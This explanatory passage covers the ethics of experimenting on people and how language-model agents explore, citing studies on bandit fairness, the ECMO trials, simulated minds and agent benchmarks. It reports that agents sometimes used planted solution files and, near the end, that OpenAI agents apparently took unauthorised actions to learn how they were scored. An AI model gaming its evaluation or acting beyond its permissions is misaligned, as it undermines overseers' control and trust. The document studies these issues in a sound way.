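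Three principles from research ethics apply to experiments on users: respect for persons (protecting their autonomy), beneficence (minimizing their risk) and justice (distributing the risk fairly). All three are harder to follow when an algorithm, not a person, chooses each experiment. A review board can approve the algorithm and limit what it may try, but it cannot review millions of decisions. Asking users for permission every time would make many services unusable, while asking only once would commit them to experiments nobody has thought of yet. If only some users agree, the system may learn little about the rest.

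### When one group pays for what another learns

Fairness is difficult even when a system applies the same rule to everyone. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) studies a navigation system that has to learn which of two bridges is quicker. The majority, 95% of users, can only use the top bridge. Among the other 5%, the minority, 19 out of 20 people can only use the bottom bridge, and one in 20 can use either.

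Among 10,000 drivers, about 9,500 therefore have to take the top bridge, 475 have to take the bottom one, and 25 can take either. The system uses confidence bounds, which give a larger bonus to the option it has less data on. By the earlier formula, √(2 ln t / n), the bonus is about 0.04 for the top bridge and 0.20 for the bottom one. The system sends the 25 drivers over the bottom bridge to gather data, even if that bridge is slightly slower.

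If the system served only the minority, it would have more information about the bottom bridge and would send those drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off when the top bridge is quicker, even though it gives the system more data overall, and helps the minority when the bottom bridge is quicker.

Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges' travel times to 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers. The minority's total loss then stays below a constant in the favourable case and grows in proportion to √T in the unfavourable one. They prove that no algorithm can always do about as well as the better option, whether that is serving everyone or serving only the minority. The bridges are so similar that T trips are too few to tell reliably which is quicker, so an algorithm that chooses well when the top bridge is better must often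 choose badly when the bottom bridge is better.

The burden can be small even when the theorem holds. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by 0.001 on a scale where a trip is worth about 0.5. About 2,500 drivers have a choice, so their total loss can't be more than about 2.5. If the difference were larger, the system would detect it sooner. In medicine, however, the difference may be between life and death, and four infants died before the Boston doctors stopped randomizing.

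Raghavan and colleagues also describe exploration as a burden that the current user bears for the benefit of future users, since the current user would always prefer the option that looks best now. A greedy algorithm avoids this burden by always picking that option, but it can fail badly because it may never try an option that early results made look poor. If people and their options vary enough, though, ordinary choices may provide the information that would otherwise require experiments. For example, if most drivers' routes used some of the roads leading to each of two bridges, their trips would reveal something about both.

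The researchers add a small random variation to every feature of every option and have the algorithm update its estimates in batches. They prove that its average loss is then close to the best any algorithm could achieve, apart from factors that grow very slowly with T. Under these conditions, the majority's presence also does almost no harm to the minority.

The proof assumes that one set of unknown weights determines rewards for every user and every option, so data about one option help to predict the others. If each option had its own weights, an earlier result by Kannan and colleagues would apply only if the greedy algorithm started with a substantial amount of data. A completely new drug is more like this second case, and doctors who always chose the treatment that looked best might never prescribe it, however varied their patients were. Before exploring deliberately, a designer should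 check whether the data are already varied enough, but sometimes they won't be, and someone will still have to try an untested option.

### Cost, constraint or consent

An agent can take its subjects' interests into account by weighing harm against the experiment's expected benefits, by setting a limit on harm, or by requiring consent before the experiment begins. These approaches can lead to different decisions about the same experiment.

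Suppose a hospital could randomize 20 more infants, with ten getting ECMO and ten getting standard care, instead of giving them all ECMO. The numbers here are invented. The doctors think there is a 90% chance that ECMO raises survival by 30 percentage points, and a 10% chance that it lowers survival by 10 points, perhaps by causing bleeding in the brain. Giving ten infants standard care would then cost

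10 × (0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.10) = 2.6

lives on average. If the trial settled the question, and the hospital would otherwise give ECMO to every later infant, it would save 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 lives for each of them. An agent that counts harm as a cost would therefore run the trial if it expected more than 260 later infants.

Suppose the agent may not reduce any participant's chance of survival by more than 5 percentage points. An infant who gets standard care loses 26 points on average, so the trial is forbidden whether there are 260 later infants or a million. It would still be forbidden if the risk were measured before random assignment, because each infant would lose 13 points.

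If consent is a precondition, the agent must check whether the parents understand the trial and agree to it. In the real trials, the doctors randomized the infants first, then asked for consent only from parents whose infants had been assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues argued that asking all parents beforehand would confuse distraught families and leave some feeling guilty for choosing wrongly. Two review boards approved the same procedure in Boston, though Ware admitted that withholding information from the other parents raised difficult questions.

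| Situation | Harm as a cost | Harm as a constraint | Consent as a precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet about which treatment is better, parents not told | Run the trial | Run the trial | Do not run it |
| Evidence as above, 1,000 later infants, parents informed and willing | Run the trial | Do not run it | Permitted |
| Evidence as above, 100 later infants, parents informed and willing | Do not run it | Do not run it | Permitted |

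An agent that treats harm to its subjects only as something to weigh against benefits gives them the weakest protection. This approach can justify almost any harm to a few people if enough others benefit later, and a system with a billion users will nearly always have enough people who could benefit. It also depends on the agent's own estimate of the benefit, which may be too high.

A constraint requires someone to choose the limit and decide whose beliefs count. Clinical equipoise is a constraint based on the expert community's beliefs, so it might permit the trial in the second row if enough experts still doubted ECMO. The limit should also apply to each person separately, because an agent with only a total harm budget, like those described earlier, could stay within it while placing all the harm on one small group.

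Asking for consent respects people's right to decide for themselves, but it doesn't make an experiment worthwhile. In the third row, willing parents would be risking their children's lives for a trial that was expected to cause more deaths than it prevented. The parents of a dying infant may also agree to almost anything. And consent from participants doesn't cover other people the experiment might affect.

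An agent could require all three. It would then reject every trial in the table, although it could run the first if the doctors told the parents and the parents agreed. This combination protects subjects best but leaves some important questions unanswered. Which approach to take is itself morally uncertain, and an agent that expects to learn a lot from an experiment is poorly suited to decide alone.

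### Technologies that are themselves experiments

Sometimes the agent can neither calculate the risks nor ask for consent. *Explorative Experiments* (Schiaffonati, 2022) describes robots searching for victims in a building after a gas leak. One version has long-range sensors but moves slowly, and another moves faster but senses less. Nobody can predict which will do better in a particular damaged building, so using either is also an experiment, and the victims cannot give informed consent to it.

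Schiaffonati calls such trials explorative experiments. They test what a machine can do and where it fails, without a theory that predicts the answer or full control over the conditions. She argues that ordinary risk assessment is inadequate because it needs operating experience that nobody has yet, and that so is a ban on anything uncertain, because it would stop development.

Her alternative is to introduce the technology gradually, following Ibo van de Poel's framework of sixteen conditions. These are based on the four principles of bioethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and distributing burdens and benefits fairly. To avoid harm, the designers of rescue robots should first learn what they can in laboratories, then try small buildings without victims, and move on to larger areas only as they gain experience. They should monitor the robots throughout, be able to stop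 them at once, and limit the damage an error can do, for example by covering the robots in soft material. They should also avoid committing too early to one design, such as a wheeled robot where a flying one would work better.

Most of these conditions are constraints that don't require exact probabilities. For example, an agent can obey a rule to try empty buildings first without knowing how likely it is to injure somebody. But the conditions leave much to judgement. "As far as reasonably possible" could mean a small precaution or a delay of several years, and people the robots could have rescued may die during any delay.

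Gradual introduction also works only for harms that appear early and on a small scale. Testing will probably reveal that a robot injures one person in a hundred. But trials with five robots might not reveal that a thousand would interfere with one another's radio signals.

### Simulated subjects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that running an experiment in simulation, instead of on people, may still cause harm if the simulation includes minds. An advanced AI trying to predict how people would react to some event could get better predictions from a more detailed model of a person's thinking, and a sufficiently detailed model might itself be conscious. The AI could then commit what Bostrom calls mind crime by putting thousands of these models through distressing situations, recording their reactions and deleting them.

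The precautions that protect people outside the computer would not prevent this harm. A shield that blocks dangerous actions might have nothing to block, because the harm would consist entirely of calculations. Making the AI more cautious about experimenting on real people could even lead it to run more simulations.

Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation could be conscious. John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Critics can reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that consciousness may be more like calculation than like rain. Nobody has found a test that settles the question.

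The AI also may not need such detailed models. The coffee robot predicted people's choices using an equation with a few weights and one number for their reliability, and nobody thinks that equation can suffer. Models much simpler than a whole brain may be good enough for most predictions. This makes mind crime less likely, but Bostrom's argument requires only that extra detail be useful for some questions, and it is unclear how much detail would be too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test that would reject every program that is a person, even if it also rejected some harmless programs. An AI could then run only the programs that passed. Such a test would be a constraint, and nobody knows how to build one that would still allow useful models of people.

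Judging an experiment by its expected harm leads to strange results. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a certain kind of model is conscious, and an AI plans to run a million of them. The expected number of victims is 1,000, although there is a 99.9% chance that there will be none. An AI that relied on this figure might prefer to experiment on 100 real people, who would certainly suffer. Some would take this as a reason to run fewer of the models, and others as a reason to distrust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by huge numbers.

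Consent is no easier to apply. The AI could ask the person it was modelling for consent, but if the model were conscious, the model would be the one to suffer, and the AI couldn't ask the model without running it.

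## How language-model agents explore and when they hold back

Unlike most of the agents described so far, a language-model agent usually has no explicit rule for when to experiment and when to stop. It combines a language model, which produces text, with software that carries out the commands in that text and returns the results to the model. The model's context is the text it can read at a given moment, including its instructions and earlier results. How much the agent explores depends on its training, its instructions and this software, so researchers have to test it to find out. Their results date quickly because a finding about one model may not hold for another released a few months later.

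### Finding information without using it

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use helpful information that they come across without looking for it. For command-line and software-repair tasks, the researchers put the complete solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. For everyday tasks such as managing email, they added a command described in its documentation as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning that they had trained further.

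On the command-line tasks, the agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On the software repairs, they used it in 6–17% of runs. The gap was widest on the everyday tasks, where gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

An agent that had learned not to cheat might also leave such a file alone. Engländer and colleagues counted the commands agents ran but didn't measure why they ran them, so their figures can't rule this out. But some of their other results are hard to explain that way. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it saw 18% of the time with a small reasoning budget and 46% with a large one. On the software repairs, giving agents a special file-editing tool as well as a command line roughly halved their use of the solutions, and it isn't obvious why an editing tool would make an agent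 more honest. The researchers suggest that agents with the tool fall back on familiar ways of using it instead of examining their surroundings. The tool did help them complete more tasks.

Training had a similar effect. The researchers trained one version of Command A Reasoning on the everyday tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, then tested both on the everyday tasks with solutions planted. The first version succeeded on 44% of single attempts and the second on 35%. With ten attempts per task, the first succeeded at least once on 66% of tasks and the second on 69%. The narrower training made each attempt more likely to succeed but also made attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

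### Learning about an environment before acting

Success at a task is a poor measure of how well an agent knows its surroundings. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents complete tasks in 30 text-based games and then answer questions about the rooms and objects. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% of the tasks and answered 59% of the questions correctly.

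This comparison slightly favors an agent that visits fewer places, because when an agent has had no chance to observe a fact, the correct answer is that it can't know, and that may be easier than remembering a detail. The differences between kinds of question are more informative. All four models tested, which also included GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, correctly answered 63–68% of questions about where things were, but only 28–44% of questions about hidden properties. An agent can see a box by walking into the room, but it has to try the lid to find out whether the box is locked. Adding a memory system improved the quiz score in only two of nine combinations of model and memory system, by less than two points each, and reduced the number of tasks completed in all nine.

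In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games with no task except to learn as much as they could in 100 steps. They then measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions each agent discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% on average, GPT-4.1 49.3% and Qwen3-4B 28.5%. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced its share to 18.8%. That training rewarded only finished tasks, so exploring beyond what a task required brought no extra reward.

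The researchers then gave each explorer's notes to an agent running Qwen3-4B and had it attempt the tasks. Compared with no notes, notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the agent's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. Notes from Qwen3-4B's own shallow exploration lowered it by 2.2 points.

Ye and colleagues found that training could correct this. They alternated five ordinary training runs with one that rewarded only the share of things discovered. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rate across the three kinds of environment.

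| Training | Starting the task at once | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training helped even when the agent had no separate time to explore. In the failed runs the researchers examined, agents with only task training repeated an action 63% of the time and never recovered from an error. Agents with exploration training repeated an action 25% of the time and recovered from an error 20% of the time. The method needs a list of things to discover in each training environment, which is easy to make for a simulated house but harder for a company's computer network. It also rewards the agent for trying everything it can, which is harmless in a simulated house but could be dangerous in a real house.

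### When the rules change without notice

An agent that has explored well may have to explore again later. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a series of cases, such as patients or machines, and four possible responses of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines which response is best. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent as many test cases as it likes and see how well every response would work. At some point the rule changes. A new factor replaces one of the old ones, and the effect of another old one reverses. Nobody tells the agent, but it can notice that its results have got worse.

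The researchers scored the agents so that choosing at random gives 0% and always choosing the best response gives 100%. The last column measures how well each agent identified what had changed.

| Model | Score | Different test cases tried | Changes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 88 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 99 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53% | 113 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 42 | 26% |
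| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 23 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 13 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 8 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 5 | 6% |

The weakest agents ran very few tests, but among the best three, more testing didn't lead to a higher score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran the most tests and reran the most old tests after the rule changed, yet it scored 14 points lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Keeping the rule fixed raised scores by 6.2 points on average. Letting agents keep a record of the cases they had already handled raised scores by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are better at using evidence than at collecting it. The second comparison is a little unfair to the agents, though, because the standard test deletes those records and most real agents would have them. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the records, and it also cut back its testing more than any other model did.

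### Planning to explore

An agent may fail to explore because it sees no need to, or because it can't tell which experiments would be informative. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 to choose experiments in seven problems from chemistry and biology. In one, the model had to find the best of 1,728 combinations of ingredients, concentration and temperature for a reaction. It could choose five combinations at a time and 50 in total, and the researchers looked up each result in existing data.

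The models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven problems but did worse on average. Their written reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time. The researchers had another language model rate how strongly each piece of reasoning favoured exploring, then compared the ratings with the experiments chosen. Higher ratings did not correlate with choosing rarer combinations or ones less like those already tried, and they correlated only weakly with covering more of the possibilities. The models kept proposing small variations on combinations already in their context, especially when they reasoned at length.

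Akke and colleagues call this a gap in competence and argue that the models sincerely intended to explore. Written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what causes a model's choices, but two further results support their view. Telling the models to explore did not change how much they explored. They explored more when given a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each untried combination, but still less than they would have by following the tool's own exploratory rules.

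The researchers also removed earlier results from the context, so that the agents could learn from them only through the tool. The agents then chose combinations about as uncertain as those chosen by Thompson sampling, and their stated intentions matched their choices better. The tool still had all the data, so this is consistent with the benefit of keeping records in AdaExploreBench. The change had no clear effect on the quality of the combinations the agents found. Some of the problems may reward staying close to a good result, and seven problems are too few to tell.

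### How ARC-AGI-3 scores could rise so fast

These weaknesses seem hard to reconcile with recent scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the agent gets no instructions or stated objective, so it has to act to discover the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, at 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

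Differences between the models explain part of this. Most of the weakest results above come from small or older models, and Claude Opus 4.5 already explored far more thoroughly than the other models in Ye and colleagues' test. But two recent models, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, still missed many of the changes in AdaExploreBench. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which might do much better.

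The tasks also differ in what they require of the agent. An agent that knows neither the rules nor the goal of a game can hardly avoid exploring. In Engländer and colleagues' tests, the agent already had a task and a usual way of doing it, so it had to notice that something unexpected was worth investigating. In AdaExploreBench, the agent had to doubt a rule that had worked until then. A model could therefore be very good at investigating an obvious mystery and still overlook one that nobody had pointed out.

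Agents can also experiment much more freely in a game. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an early version of the test allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game and used the number of steps only to break ties. Akke and colleagues' models had between 30 and 100 experiments for each problem, so choosing the wrong ones mattered much more.

Finally, the scores depend on the surrounding software as well as the model, so they shouldn't be read as measures of a fixed ability to explore. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Akke and colleagues also changed how their agents explored by changing what was in the context.

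The games may also be easier than they look. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, claims that simple strategies, such as repeating one action 50 to 200 times, work on all 25 public games, so these games can't be used to distinguish intelligent exploration from crude tricks. The criticism applies less to the Foundation's verified scores, which come from games that aren't public. Liew's random agent also scored 0 on the public games, which suggests that an agent is unlikely to find the right trick by luck.

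### Letting a formula choose the question

If language models can think of good hypotheses but struggle to pick informative experiments, a designer could use a formula to pick them instead. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify an animal, celebrity or object by asking yes-no questions. Twenty questions that each halved the possibilities could distinguish about a million of them, so a good player should usually win.

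Before each question, the method has the language model list possible answers to the game and discards any that conflict with the replies so far. The model then suggests several questions and estimates the probability of a "yes" to each one under each remaining answer. The method uses these probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest. Like the greedy methods described earlier, it doesn't plan beyond the next question.

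As with the earlier choice of which scan to label, a question can have an unpredictable answer and still provide little useful information. In the paper's illustration, asking whether a famous man is European provides 0.80 bits of information, while asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal provides only 0.01, although the two answers are almost equally hard to predict.

The table shows how often GPT-4o had the right answer at the end of the game.

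| How the agent chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model reasons first, then asks | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| The model picks from a list of suggested questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The question that splits the possible answers most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Highest expected information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
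| The same, but without discarding answers that conflict with earlier replies | 25% | 52% | 19% |

GPT-4o did much worse when it picked from the suggested questions itself than when the formula picked. But the formula helped little when the model's beliefs were wrong. Without the check, GPT-4o kept considering answers that earlier replies had ruled out, and in the animals and things categories it did worse than when it asked questions freely. The full method raised the average success rate across six models and all three categories from 30% to 71%. The other five models were GPT-4o mini, two versions of Llama 3, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B. These models are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

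A second language model answered the questions, and the method still worked well when that model differed from the one asking. Real people would be less predictable. Asking also carried no penalty and did no harm, so the agent did not have to decide whether a question was worth asking.

Scientific experiments are harder to choose than yes-no questions. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, 2025) provides ten simulated scientific problems in which an agent designs experiments, sees the results and revises its theory. Because the researchers wrote the simulations, they know the true model and can calculate how informative each experiment was. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the scoring compares the agent's choice with the best of 100 random designs. If the best random design would yield 0.8 bits of information and the agent chose one worth 0.3, its shortfall is 0.5 bits. The benchmark also tests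 understanding by having the agent explain its theory to another agent, which then makes predictions from the explanation. Gandhi reports that every approach tried at the time struggled both to design experiments and to find the right theory.

### Handing over a decision

An agent that might do damage also needs to recognize when it should not act alone. The theorems about mentors require the agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations, so it needs some sign that a situation is unfamiliar. For a language model, one candidate is the perplexity of its own proposed action, which measures how improbable the action's words are according to the model.

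In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) used this to decide when a cheap model should hand over to an expensive one. They tested handovers from Qwen3-80B to GPT-5.2 on 400 household tasks in a text-based simulation.

| Who chose the actions | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, handing over at random | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, handing over when perplexity was high | 80.8% | $16.25 |
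| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Handing over about 15% of the decisions was enough to match GPT-5.2 at roughly a third of the cost. However, handing over decisions at random gave most of the improvement, so much of the benefit came simply from having a better model make some of them. In a second simulation, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the combination completed 95% of tasks and GPT-5.2 alone completed 99%.

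Perplexity was only a rough guide to mistakes. Among 2,411 of Qwen3-80B's steps that GPT-5.2 judged right or wrong, a randomly chosen wrong step had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen right one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the household tasks, the agent also tended to hand over late, after it had gone a long way in the wrong direction. A late handover can still help in a search for a lost mug, but it would be useless if the agent had already deleted the wrong files.

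Asking the agent how confident it is may not work much better. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Some agents were overconfident late in a run, but averaging over all the steps hid this.

Lin and colleagues also point out that an agent's confidence can be accurate for each step but not for the whole run. Suppose an agent is right to be 99% confident in every step. If its errors are independent, it has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without one. If all its errors occur together in the same few runs, the chance could be as high as 99%. An agent deciding whether to start a long, irreversible job needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and it can't work that out from its confidence in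 single steps.

### Checking before an irreversible step

An agent can identify what would make its next action harmful and check for it, instead of relying on a confidence score. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that it remembers as containing only temporary files. Somebody may have started using the folder for shared results since then, so the agent can look up who owns it before deleting it.

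*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) turns this into a general rule. The agent keeps a list of plausible situations long enough to include the true one at least 95% of the time. It takes an action only if that action would be safe in every situation on the list, much like the earlier check based on the worst plausible hypothesis. If no action passes, it runs a harmless test chosen to rule out the situations that prevent it from acting. If that doesn't settle the matter, it waits, asks somebody with more authority or gives up.

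Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a simulation that used no language models. The simulated agents had memories that were out of date, contradictory or deliberately falsified, or permissions that had changed.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Gave up or referred the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible situation | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Give up when the evidence conflicts | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% |
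| Run one random test, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without tests | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two tests | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

In this simulation, the agent without tests avoided harm largely by leaving more than half of its tasks unfinished. With tests, it was almost exactly as safe and finished nearly all of its tasks, using about one test for every two tasks. Even a randomly chosen test prevented most of the unsafe actions.

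The tests were unusually good, however, because they never gave a wrong answer or did any damage. The simulated agent also always had the true situation among the possibilities it started with. When the researchers left the true situation out 10% of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, and more testing couldn't help the agent because all the descriptions it could choose from were false. A language model that had to come up with the possibilities itself would probably miss some.

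Small risks still add up over many actions. Akewar and Ranjan note that their guarantee covers a single decision, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among all the decisions in a job.

An agent may also have a reason to experiment where it has no permission. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had taken unauthorised actions, apparently to learn how they were being scored. A rule that makes an agent hand over only when it is unsure of its next step wouldn't stop an agent that is confident but lacks permission. SafeCommit can treat an action as unsafe if permission is missing, but Akewar and Ranjan stress that the part of the system that decides what is safe should be independent of the model proposing the actions, because an agent that judged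 its own actions could justify making an exception.
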